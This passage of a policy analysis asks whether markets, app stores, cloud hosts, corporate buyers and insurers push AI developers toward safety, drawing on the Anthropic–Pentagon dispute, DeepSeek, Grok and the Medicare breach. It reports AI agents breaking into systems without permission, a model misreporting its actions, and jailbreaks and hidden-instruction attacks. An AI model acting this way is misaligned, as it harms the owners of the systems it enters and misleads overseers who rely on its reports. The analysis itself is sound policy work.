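The 180-day period for removing Claude ended on 1 September, counting from 5 March. It is unclear how much the Pentagon has removed. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, but the government told Lin that the company's federal contracts had not ended.

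Contractors may not use Claude "as part of the performance" of a defence contract that contains the ban. The ban plainly covers a Claude-based tool that analyses satellite images for the Air Force. It is less clear whether it covers Claude-based accounting software in the same contractor's back office, so some contractors may drop Anthropic altogether to be safe.

### May the military turn down a model that might refuse?

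The government's strongest argument is that soldiers need to know in advance what their equipment will do. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to engage". Michael claimed that Anthropic's leaders, at a December 2025 meeting, expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception, which no commander would want to do during an attack.

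In her earlier *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Lin summarised the Pentagon's position that it, not a private company, must judge which functions are safe for its AI tools. Military officials, unlike Amodei, answer to an elected president and to Congress. Speaking for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

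These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else. Lin accepted that it could, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch suppliers. The same reasons may even justify keeping Claude out of contractors' work on weapons, since software used by a subcontractor can refuse a task as easily as software used by the Pentagon.

They don't justify Trump's order to civilian agencies or Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the military. The government's later behaviour also makes the alleged danger less convincing. The National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, began deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model in April, according to news reports cited by Lin.

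### What other suppliers might conclude

Critics worry about the effect on other contractors. Henderson wrote that a contractor must now "agree to the Secretary's demands" or risk a designation. Trade associations told Lin that their members had seen contracts terminated and partnerships frozen, and that they feared similar treatment without any findings or process. A contracting industry source told Nextgov/FCW, a government technology news site, that companies feared losing work over their past public stances, "not because you've done a poor job", as quoted in Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.

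So far this is better evidence of fear than of changed behaviour. But whether Lin or Katsas was right about the Pentagon's motives, other suppliers can see that a company restricted its product, argued about it in public and was then excluded. The easiest way for them to avoid the same risk is not to restrict their products or argue about restrictions in public.

Whether this makes AI less safe depends on what kind of restriction suppliers give up. Usage restrictions limit what the customer may do with a model, while model safety concerns how the model itself behaves, such as whether it resists malicious instructions or helps a terrorist build a weapon. A developer's terms of use can be strict or lax regardless of how well it has tested the model.

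Anthropic's surveillance restriction mainly limits how Claude is used. Its restriction on autonomous weapons is partly about model safety, because the company argued that Claude would make too many mistakes. Tests could, in principle, settle that claim.

A challenger such as xAI would likely conclude that limits on use reduce sales. xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms and gained access to classified systems while Anthropic was losing its own.

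The implications for model safety are less obvious, because the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's usage restrictions, not to how thoroughly it tested or protected its models. A competing developer could make its model harder to hijack without upsetting any military buyer, and might even please one.

Refusals are different, because the D.C. Circuit's reasoning covers any refusal that a developer trains into a model. Training a model not to explain how nerve agents work might stop a terrorist, but it might also stop an army laboratory that is developing an antidote. The developer could sell the laboratory a special version, much as Anthropic does with Claude Gov, and keep the refusals for everyone else. That would solve the problem but cost money, so a challenger with less money might instead train fewer refusals into all its models.

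Under the majority's reading, FASCSA could also penalise a developer for having a safeguard but is unlikely to penalise one for lacking it. A developer that adds refusals may count as manipulating its model, whereas one that never trained its model to refuse requests probably wouldn't.

Anthropic could not end its exclusion by making Claude safer, because Hegseth's original condition was that the company accept all lawful uses. The government later told Lin it feared Anthropic might alter its models whatever the contract said. She took this as a concession that accepting the terms by the deadline wouldn't have been enough. It is now unclear what Anthropic would have to do to be readmitted.

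### Rivals' answers and Anthropic's revenue

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors and that none had ever raised the same concerns. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer" with the department. Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, but he was not a neutral judge of a competitor's contract, and the memo doesn't establish what OpenAI conceded. The seven companies on classified networks by May presumably accepted some version of the lawful-use term under Hegseth's January order.

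Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

Anthropic lost some business in the first weeks. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would eliminate between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected with the Pentagon. It put the total loss for 2026 at several billion dollars.

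Lin suspended most of the measures on 26 March, so nobody can check that estimate against what happened. The government cited news reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing. Lin gave the reports little weight because her injunction was protecting the company by then. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion since the exclusion.

This growth doesn't show that the dispute helped Anthropic, or even that it did no harm. The company might have grown faster without it, and rising sales elsewhere could hide a heavy loss of business from defence contractors. But Anthropic could evidently afford to keep its two restrictions while it fought in court. A company that depended on the Pentagon for much of its income would find that far harder.

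## App stores and cloud platforms as points of control

Anthropic could hold out against the Pentagon because it had plenty of other customers. A developer removed from Apple's and Google's app stores, the two largest, would find it much harder to make up the loss. DeepSeek made changes to get its app back into the stores in South Korea, and xAI made changes to avoid removal.

Cloud hosts could also insist on safer models. How much influence they have depends largely on whether the developer keeps its weights private.

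### What a store or a cloud host can block

| How people reach a model | What an app store can do | What a cloud host can do |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's phone app | Reject or remove it | Nothing, unless the app depends on the host's machines |
| The developer's website | Nothing | Nothing, unless the site depends on the host's machines |
| Another company's product | Reject or remove that product's app | Refuse to supply the model, or filter its answers |
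| Downloaded weights | Nothing | Refuse to run them on its own machines |

The largest gap in an app store's control is that it can't block a developer's website. ThaiCERT's *South Korea Temporarily Suspends DeepSeek App Downloads Over Data Protection Concerns* (2025) noted that DeepSeek's website kept working after its app was removed from Korean stores in February 2025. People who already had the app could presumably keep using it, since the suspension covered only new downloads. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* recommend the "open Internet" to developers who dislike the store's rules.

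iPhone users in some markets, including the EU and Japan, can also get apps from other marketplaces. Apple still reviews those apps, but against fewer rules. In the February 2026 version of the guidelines, the rules on privacy and physical harm applied to them, while the rules on pornography and on moderating users' content did not. An app that Apple had expelled for making sexualised pictures of adults might therefore have returned through another marketplace.

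Google has gained some control over other Android stores. Since 30 September 2026, it has required developers to be verified before people in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand can install their apps from participating stores on certified Android devices. Verification identifies an app's developer without assessing the app's safety, but it could make it harder for an expelled developer to return under another name.

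App store reviewers examine one version of an app, but the model usually runs on the developer's servers, where the developer can change it without submitting the app for review again. No review of the app could have caught the change to the system prompt that apparently set off Grok's antisemitic posts.

### What the stores' rules ask of AI apps

Apple makes developers responsible for any chatbot in their apps. Developers must filter objectionable material, let users report it, respond promptly and be able to block abusive users. Apple may also reject an app that risks physical harm. A chatbot that explained how to make a poison might break this rule, although Apple's examples are things like inaccurate medical apps and dangerous dares.

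Another rule, which Apple tightened in November 2025, covers personal data (Sifaoui, 2025, *Apple updates App Store rules on data use*). Apps must now say where they send personal data, including to another company's AI, and get the user's permission first. Apple seems to enforce this. In *iOS App Review*, a post on Apple's developer site, a developer complains that Apple repeatedly rejected an app because it didn't make clear what data it sent to an outside AI service or who received it. The rule is the same for apps that use DeepSeek and apps that use OpenAI, and leaves users to decide which company they trust.

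Google Play's policy on AI-generated content covers apps built around a chatbot and apps that generate images or video. Developers must prevent restricted content, such as material that facilitates child abuse, and let users report offensive answers without leaving the app.

Google comes closest to requiring safety tests. According to a summary on thenote.app, its guidance for developers of AI apps (Google, 2024) requires them to test models thoroughly for harmful or offensive output and warns that Google might later ask for records of the tests. But the summary lists no particular tests or minimum standard. Apple tells developers to test for crashes and bugs, and seems to have no similar rule about a model's output or behavior.

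Neither app store appears to ask developers for the results of dangerous-capability tests. DeepSeek, which has published none for its latest model, can therefore meet the stores' rules as easily as a developer that tests thoroughly. Apple's reviewers probably couldn't judge a biological-weapons evaluation, but Apple could ask AI developers to link to their test results, just as it already makes every app link to a privacy policy. Buyers could then see which developers had no results to link to.

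### DeepSeek's return to the Korean stores

DeepSeek launched its app in South Korea in January 2025. The country's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, soon complained that the app "lacked transparency about third-party data transfers" and might be collecting too much personal information, according to GZERO Media's *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek*. On the evening of 15 February, the app disappeared from the Korean versions of both app stores. Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025) described this as a pause by DeepSeek while it worked with the regulator, so the company seems to have cooperated from the start.

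The regulator said it would lift the suspension once DeepSeek complied with Korean privacy law. On 24 April it announced that DeepSeek had sent users' information and prompts to companies in China and the United States without the users' consent, according to a Reuters story in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea data protection authority finds DeepSeek breached data privacy rules*.

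DeepSeek's app was available to download again in South Korea four days later. DeepSeek had revised its privacy policy, published it in Korean and accepted some of the regulator's recommendations, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. The Sun (Malaysia)'s *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension* reported that users could now refuse to let DeepSeek transfer their personal information to the companies in China and the United States.

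DeepSeek could meet this restriction's condition for readmission, and it met enough of it to return in about ten weeks. It didn't have to change owners or leave China, which is roughly what it would take to satisfy the US Department of Homeland Security. The case is also evidence that DeepSeek cares about reaching consumers, because a company that gives its models away might have ignored the regulator and let Koreans use the website.

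But the changes took little effort, and none of them made the model safer. The Korean regulator, a privacy authority, hadn't asked about hijacking or jailbreaks and had no particular reason to.

### The Berlin regulator's notice to Apple and Google

On 6 May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, told DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from the German app stores, stop sending personal data to China, or meet the EU's legal requirements for such transfers. DeepSeek did none of these, so on 27 June she notified Apple and Google under Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a provision for reporting illegal content to the platforms that carry it (Berlin Data Protection Commissioner, 2025). The two companies then had to review the notice and decide whether to block the app.

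Regulators normally fine companies for breaching EU privacy law, and blocking an app over a breach would be new, according to heise online's *Berlin data protection authority wants DeepSeek to be blocked in app stores*. Kamp probably tried it because DeepSeek had ignored her and a fine might be hard to collect from a company in Hangzhou. Apple and Google run their European stores through Irish subsidiaries, which EU regulators can easily reach.

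There are good objections to using the stores this way. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* points out that these notices aren't binding, and asks whether Apple and Google should act as "quasi-judicial arbiters" of complex privacy disputes. An app might be considered illegal in one EU country and lawful in another. A store also has little evidence of its own about what happens to data in China. To avoid trouble, it may remove an app whenever a regulator complains, even if the complaint is wrong.

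The Korean and Berlin regulators had much the same complaint but set different conditions. The Korean regulator let the app return once users could refuse the transfers. Kamp, in Berlin, wanted convincing proof that German users' data would be as well protected in China as in the EU, which DeepSeek can't promise while Chinese law gives the authorities access. Her condition therefore depends partly on DeepSeek's origin, but the company could still meet it by keeping the data out of China, which would cost more than rewriting a privacy policy.

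Neither condition would change how the model answers dangerous requests.

### Apple's private threat to remove Grok

In January 2026, when Grok was producing huge numbers of sexualised images of real people, three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove Grok and X from their app stores until Musk dealt with the problem (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*).

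The senators relied on the stores' own rules. Their letter, quoted in MacTech's *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes* (2026), cited Google's threat of "immediate removal" for apps that don't prohibit the exploitation of children, and Apple's ban on content that is "just plain creepy". They also argued that leaving Grok alone would make it harder to believe the companies' claim that their stores are safer than direct downloads. Apple and Google use that claim to defend their control over apps, both in court and against proposed competition laws. The senators added that both companies had moved quickly, under pressure from the Department of Homeland Security, to remove apps for reporting immigration enforcement.

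Apple said little in public. Its reply to the senators came out in April, when NBC News obtained it. According to MacTech's quotations and Shivam, in *Apple warned Musk's xAI of removing Grok from App Store*, this is what happened:

1. Apple found that X and Grok both broke its guidelines, and asked their developers for a plan to improve moderation.
2. The developers submitted an update to Grok, which Apple rejected because the changes didn't go far enough.
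3. They submitted new versions of both apps. Apple decided that X had largely fixed its violations but Grok hadn't. It rejected Grok again and warned that it could remove the app.
4. After more changes, Apple found that Grok had "substantially improved" and approved it.

The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* counts only one rejection before the approval.

During this period xAI limited access to its image tools and restricted edits to pictures of real people. Apple's review may explain these changes, as Shivam suggests, and Apple did reject xAI's first attempt. But state attorneys general and foreign governments were also investigating, so it is hard to say how much Apple contributed.

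NBC News found in April that Grok still sometimes made sexualised images of people without their consent, though fewer than in January. Some users got around Grok's restrictions by asking for revealing clothing.

Even so, this is a clearer case of market discipline than anything in xAI's dealings with the US government, because Apple made the company improve Grok before it could release an update. Apple had this leverage because it must approve each new version. A developer that wants to keep adding features to its iPhone app has to submit updates regularly, and Apple can reject them without removing an app that people already use.

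Apple also wasted some of this influence by keeping the threat secret. Other developers couldn't learn what standard Grok had failed to meet, and "substantially improved" sets no clear limit on the number of such images. Apple never carried out the threat, either. If thousands of sexualised images of children didn't lead Apple to remove Grok even temporarily, a large developer might reasonably conclude that it will always get another chance.

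Apple's and Google's app stores both still carried Grok in December 2026, according to *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026).

### Stricter rules and patchy enforcement

In June 2026, Apple added a process similar to its earlier handling of Grok to its App Store rules. If Apple finds prohibited content in an app, it will ask the developer to remove the content and provide a plan to comply. Depending on the answer, Apple may remove the app "until you can demonstrate improvements", as quoted in MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026). This is a true condition of readmission, based on conduct and open to any developer. In serious or repeated cases, Apple can remove the app immediately.

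On 16 October Apple went further and explicitly required apps to prevent and remove intimate images made without consent, including AI-generated ones. It also clarified its ban on developers who hide a feature during review and switch it on after approval, according to its developer news page *Siri AI is now open to all developers*. Apps that facilitate child exploitation will lose access to other iPhone marketplaces as well as Apple's own store, which narrows the gap in the February rules.

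Apple had been under pressure for most of the year over "nudify" apps, which undress people in photographs. Researchers found dozens of them in its store in January and showed in April that the store's search suggestions and advertisements led users to them, according to TuttoTech's *Apple cambia le regole dell'App Store* (2026). In July, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sent Apple and Google letters demanding that they remove such apps, according to Digital Trends' *Apple is tightening App Store rules*. TuttoTech reports that the demand to Apple covered eight apps, while UA.News' *Apple Requires Developers to Remove Non-Consensual Sexual Images*, citing The Verge, reports 13 and adds that Apple said it had complied.

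The European Parliament approved a partial ban on nudify apps in March, and the British government proposed that tech companies be required to act on such images within 48 hours, according to Cybernews' *Apple tightens App Store rules to keep AI nudification apps out*. Apple may have tightened its rules as much to prepare for new laws as to respond to customers.

In November the same three senators wrote to Apple and Google again because, despite the new rules, apps advertised as making sexual images of people without their consent were still widely available and had earned more than $100 million. Developers often added the tools after passing review, according to *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of 'Nudify' Apps* (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2026). Sherman, who campaigns on the issue for the advocacy group UltraViolet, cites a Wired investigation that found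 a network of more than 400 apps with such features.

Apple says that last year it kept out more than 150,000 apps with safety issues and closed more than 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse. These figures don't measure how many harmful apps got through.

The stores also earn money from the apps they police. Apple takes a commission on in-app purchases, and its standard rate in Taiwan was 30% until the end of October 2026. Sherman cites an estimate by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, that Apple and Google had made $3.9 billion from nudify apps "such as Grok". That is nearly 40 times the senators' figure, probably because it includes general-purpose apps that most people pay for to do other things, so it would be unfair to treat it all as profit from abuse. But this revenue may explain why a store would rather get Grok to improve than remove it. The store has much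 less to lose by removing a small app that does nothing but undress people.

### A DeepSeek model in the cloud

A German travel company that wants a cheap chatbot to handle bookings might choose a DeepSeek model. If it used DeepSeek's own service, its customers' questions would go to China, which Kamp objected to. It could instead rent the same model from a cloud host in Frankfurt, and DeepSeek would never see the questions.

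Cloud hosting therefore removes the data-transfer risk behind the Korean and German cases, but it doesn't fix the model's weaknesses, and neither does running the weights on one's own servers. Someone could still send the travel company an email with hidden instructions that trick its chatbot into forwarding other customers' bookings. A user with a good jailbreak could still get the chatbot to write malware.

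A platform that hosts an AI model could put a filter between the model and its users to block dangerous answers. It could test the model before listing it, which is especially useful when the developer has published no results of its own. It could also refuse to list the model.

Hosts can also make customers accept terms of use, but these do less for safety. The terms might ban the travel company from producing malware, and the host could close its account for doing so. But the terms do not stop a stranger from hijacking the chatbot, and they do not bind DeepSeek.

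If something goes wrong, the travel company will probably suffer first, through angry customers and perhaps a fine. The host may suffer if criminals misuse its service, though it can use its contracts to pass much of the cost to its own customers. People whose bookings leak, or whose computers the malware infects, bear the rest of the harm. DeepSeek bears almost none, because it gave the weights away and may never know that the travel company exists.

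Market discipline depends on a developer losing revenue when customers leave. The travel company can switch to another model after a bad experience, but DeepSeek loses no payment when it does. If a host dropped DeepSeek's models, DeepSeek would lose some reputation and influence, but it might even gain a few customers for its own paid service. A host that adds good filters makes the model safer for its own customers but gives DeepSeek no reason to improve the next one.

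### Cloud hosts and closed models

A cloud host probably has more influence over xAI. Because xAI keeps the weights of its best models private, a host can offer them only with xAI's agreement, and xAI presumably expects to be paid. The host could require dangerous-capability tests before offering the models. If xAI refused, it would lose sales, while the host could still offer other developers' models.

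Checks of this kind are feasible, since the Pentagon's cloud providers have helped to test new versions of Claude. But the Pentagon is an unusually demanding customer, and it pays for careful testing. An ordinary business that wants a chatbot quickly is less likely to ask for months of testing.

A cloud platform's incentives to screen models for safety are mixed. A serious incident could embarrass it, and a reputation for careful selection might attract cautious customers such as banks. But it earns money whenever someone uses a model it hosts, and it wants to offer whatever its competitors do. If it rejected Grok over weak test results, a customer who wanted Grok could buy it directly from xAI, and the platform would lose the sale.

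## What corporate buyers ask for and what they buy

A cloud host has little reason to insist on safety tests that its business customers don't ask for. Large companies vet their AI suppliers, but mostly with checks designed for ordinary software. From these, buyers can learn whether a supplier is careless with data, but they learn much less about how its models behave.

### How a large company buys a model

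Suppose a bank wants a model that reads customers' emails and drafts replies. Its security, legal and purchasing staff would typically work through checks like these:

| Check | What the bank learns | Would it reveal poor safeguards? | Would it reveal weak dangerous-capability testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security questionnaire | How the developer says it protects data and systems | Only if it includes questions about the model | Only if the bank asks for the results |
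| SOC 2 report | Whether the developer's security controls satisfied an outside accountant | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Whether the developer has a process for managing AI risks | Indirectly at best | Indirectly at best |
| Data terms | Where the emails go, who keeps them and whether the developer trains on them | No | No |
| Indemnity | Which lawsuits the developer will pay for | No | No |
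| Pilot | How well the model does the bank's own work | Yes, if the bank attacks the model | No |
| Contract | What the developer must report and when the bank can leave | Only if it requires reports on safeguards | Only if it requires the results |

Many buyers start from a standard questionnaire, such as the Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. It covers topics such as encryption, access to data and incident response. A developer could answer all of it well without having tested whether its model helps people make weapons. The alliance also has a version for AI suppliers that covers attacks on models, but buyers still have to rely on the developer's own account, as do cities that use the GovAI FactSheet.

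A SOC 2 report is better evidence because an independent accounting firm examines the supplier's controls. Every report covers security, and the supplier can choose to add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the reliability of its data processing. For a Type 2 report, the more demanding version, the auditor tests whether the controls worked over several months. An auditor might well have found the database that DeepSeek left open to the internet, if that database was part of the system under review. An auditor probably wouldn't have caught Grok's sexualised images of strangers, because a company can tightly control access to its servers and still let users generate such images.

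ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, comes closest to covering AI safety. To be certified, a company must set an AI policy, assess how its systems could affect people and society, decide how to test them, and review its own work regularly. An outside auditor checks this. The standard doesn't list dangerous capabilities to test for or set a pass mark, and the company decides which of its activities the certificate covers. A developer might study bias in hiring decisions carefully, write only a page about biological weapons, and still pass. A good auditor might question this, but the buyer would see only the certificate.

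The bank learns even less about safety from its lawyers' checks. Data terms matter a great deal to a bank, since a developer that trained on emails from the bank's customers could expose their finances. Indemnities usually cover claims that a model's output infringes copyright. The developer may offer this cover only if the bank leaves the developer's filters on, which gives the bank a reason to keep them. The indemnity doesn't compensate a stranger whose computer is infected by malware that the model wrote.

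The pilot is the only stage at which the bank sees how the model behaves. Staff usually test whether it is accurate, fast and cheap enough. A careful bank would also try to hijack the model, because the bank itself would suffer if a criminal did so. It has no such self-interest in testing whether the model could help someone make a pathogen, and no staff who could judge the results.

A bank could at least ask an AI developer which dangerous capabilities it tested for and where it published the results. One bank asking this probably wouldn't change much, but many buyers use the same questionnaires, so adding the question to a standard form would put it to many suppliers at once. A developer that already publishes its tests could answer with almost no extra work.

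### What surveys can and can't tell

Surveys that ask buyers to rank their priorities are hard to interpret. A manager who ranks "security" above price could be thinking of leaked customer records, hijacked agents or jailbreaks, and only the last two depend on the model's own safeguards. The answer also doesn't commit the manager to spending anything. If the survey comes from a company that sells security tools or an investor in an AI developer, the sample and wording may favour that company's products or the investor's holdings.

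A choice experiment would be more informative. Researchers could show buyers pairs of models that differ in price, accuracy and safety test results, and estimate from their choices how much extra they would pay for a safer one. The experiment would have to measure resistance to hijacking separately from refusal to help with weapons, because a buyer such as a bank might pay a lot for the first, which protects the bank itself, and nothing for the second, which mainly protects other people.

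### Cheap Chinese models in American products

Purchases are better evidence still, and many American companies have been willing to use DeepSeek's models. Mint's *US bans DeepSeek AI from government systems* names three that use them in their services: Snowflake (data storage and analysis), Vercel (website and app hosting) and OpenRouter (access for software developers to many models through one connection). These examples don't show how many of the three companies' customers choose DeepSeek over the alternatives.

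The main attraction of DeepSeek's models is price. Mint reports strong interest from start-ups because developers pay much less for them than for closed models from the big American companies. A start-up pays for its model every time someone uses its product, so a cheaper model can make the difference between profit and loss. Open weights help keep the price down because any host can offer the same model and must compete with the others.

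Mint also reports DeepSeek's claim that it trained an early model for about $6 million, compared with roughly $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. The comparison is of limited use to a buyer, who pays to run the model and may also have to pay for filters and testing that a safer model wouldn't need.

A company can block DeepSeek's app on its network and still use the model through an American host, which is consistent if its only worry is data going to China. It may also use DeepSeek without knowing. Tamindir's *DeepSeek, ABD Devlet Kurumlarında Yasaklandı* (2026) cites reporting by The Register that this could happen to government agencies through gateways such as OpenRouter. It could also happen to a business whose software supplier sends each request to whichever model is cheapest. That business can't judge DeepSeek's safety record because it doesn't know it is using DeepSeek.

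The US order published in October 2026 doesn't bind private companies, but experts cited in The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) thought it might influence how software firms, cloud providers and other businesses choose their models. The order can also apply to outside vendors' software, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). A vendor with both government and private customers would then have to maintain a separate version without DeepSeek or remove it for everyone, which may well be cheaper.

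But the experts spoke within days of the order's publication, and there doesn't yet seem to be good evidence that companies have changed their choices. Companies that use an American host may see no need to. Tamindir reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, reads the order as covering such hosting and considers that excessive.

If companies do leave DeepSeek, they will have little reason to choose a safer model, because the order names only DeepSeek and they can switch to other cheap Chinese models.

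### Did customers leave after the agent incidents?

From July to September 2026, leading AI developers disclosed that their agents had entered or probed other organisations' systems without permission, mostly during testing or training. If serious incidents drive customers away, some customers should have left these developers that autumn.

No company or government seems to have publicly suspended or dropped OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta because of the incidents. Some customers may have left quietly or put off buying more. OpenAI's reported revenue kept rising, but the reports relied on unnamed sources and don't show how much faster it might have grown without the incidents.

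One reason to stay was that most of the incidents didn't involve products customers used. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* explains that the incidents came largely from OpenAI's internal evaluations. Many involved models the company never intended to release, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. A bank that used OpenAI's public model to draft emails could reasonably conclude that its own risk hadn't changed much. The usual purchasing checks wouldn't have warned it either, because they cover the product and the protection of customers' data, but not how well a developer contains the models it is still working on.

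Customers also had few obvious alternatives. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for software developers, but both had disclosed incidents, as had Meta. ITPro traced some of these incidents to mistakes in the set-up of tests by Irregular, an outside testing firm that worked with all three. Switching between them would have required new contracts and new checks for a doubtful gain in safety. Market discipline works much better when a competitor has a clearly better record.

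OpenAI voluntarily halted training of its newest models and said it would resume only with additional safeguards in place, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses AI training, launches ‘extensive’ review after multiple rogue agent incidents*. It also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In internal tests, the model sometimes acted without asking permission, used outside tools even when that might be unsafe, and wasn't always honest about what it had done.

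Fear of losing customers may have contributed to the cancellation. A company that uses an agent to pay invoices needs to know which ones it has paid, so a model that misreports its actions is a bad product as well as an unsafe one. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. But she also described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and stopping it from giving up too easily, and customers want both. Lawmakers and technology experts were also pressing AI companies to slow down at the time, so the cancellation can't be attributed to customers alone.

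### How Australia responded

The Australian government had as good a reason as anyone to turn away from OpenAI. Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, read parts of internal files and settings, but OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

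Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August but did not tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff found the email the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

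Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of his "extreme concern" and criticised the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the government set up a taskforce and began a forensic investigation. The government also ordered every federal department and agency to check its own systems for weaknesses, with the most important checks due by the end of the year, according to Playtech's *După incidentul OpenAI, sistemele informatice intră sub lupă*.

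Accounts of the response don't mention a suspension of OpenAI's products. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* quotes Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, as saying that Australia could not "run away from" AI and had to engage with the leading developers. OpenAI is not expected to be penalised for the breach, which Albanese called minor.

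Yet Australia had banned DeepSeek from federal systems in February 2025 as an unacceptable security risk, without waiting for a break-in. The two decisions can be reconciled because the DeepSeek ban protects what officials type into a chatbot, while a ban on ChatGPT wouldn't have protected the Medicare portal. OpenAI's agent could have broken in even if no Australian official had ever used the company's products. Dropping OpenAI would have punished the company, and the government may have thought it would lose more from that than OpenAI would.

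Market discipline depends on buyers being willing to punish a supplier even when doing so doesn't make them more secure. If a government won't do this after an AI agent has broken into one of its websites, a private company that wasn't affected is even less likely to.

The government turned to legislation instead. On 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). It plans to create an AI safety regulator with the power to impose significant penalties, and to introduce a bill in 2027. It is considering whether to make developers manage serious risks from their models, allow independent evaluation, publish safety frameworks and report incidents quickly. These duties would address AI safety much more directly than the bank's usual checks do. The review also proposed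 that the government consider a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm.

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome mandatory incident reporting, and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to disclose incidents, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. Bot Mutiny reports that Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, wants criminal liability for the people who run AI companies because he thinks the companies are so rich that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough". If he is right about fines, losing some Australian government contracts would hardly worry them either.

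While it waits for the law, Australia could use its purchasing power to require every AI supplier to report within days if one of the supplier's agents enters a government system, even if the government doesn't use that agent. This would directly address OpenAI's delay and wouldn't need a vote in parliament, but it would bind only companies that want to sell to the government.

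## Insurance and the price of a developer's risk

A company that uses an unsafe model may not care much about the harm the model does to strangers, but its liability insurer may have to pay them if they sue. Unlike most buyers of AI, the insurer therefore has a financial reason to care about other people's losses. It could in principle charge higher premiums when a developer has a poor safety record, but many insurers are still deciding whether to cover AI at all.

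### How an insurer can press for safety

Suppose a travel company wants liability insurance for a booking chatbot that it has built on another company's model. The insurer can influence the chatbot's safety in four ways:

1. It asks questions before offering a policy. Can the chatbot issue refunds, or only suggest them? Who can overrule it? Has anyone tried to hijack it?
2. It charges a lower premium for a safer system.
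3. It attaches conditions, such as keeping logs and leaving the filters on. A company that breaks them may get nothing after an accident.
4. It refuses cover. If the travel company's business partners insist on insurance, this could end the project.

Insurers have pushed for safety in other technologies, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples. American property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the fire risk from electrical equipment, and they came to use its mark as an informal test of whether to cover a product. Malpractice insurers studied past claims against anaesthetists and cut premiums by 15–25% for those who adopted safer practices. Deaths from anaesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, though not all of that fall was due to insurers.

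Cyber insurance, which is closer to AI, has a weaker record. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars generally doubt it has made customers more secure, and that it can even encourage crime. They cite a survey of German businesses in which cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured firms, compared with 250% across the economy. Firms that buy insurance may have been more careful to begin with, which could explain some of the difference.

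### Who buys the cover

Companies that deploy AI models buy insurance against claims over how they use them. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its chatbot misled a passenger about refunds. An airline's insurer wants it to use a reliable chatbot, which might mean choosing a safer model. This affects the model's developer only if enough paying customers switch. Companies that run DeepSeek's free weights pay it nothing, so it loses no revenue if they switch to another model.

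A developer can also buy insurance against claims against it. The insurer could put direct pressure on the developer by asking about its dangerous-capability tests and security, and charging more if the answers were poor.

The new AI policies are mostly for deployers. Testudo, a specialist in AI liability, said before its launch that it would not yet insure AI developers, or even companies that customise a developer's model. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, Testudo left them out because traditional technology policies already cover them. Those policies typically pay when a faulty product or service costs a customer money.

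### Silent cover and the new exclusions

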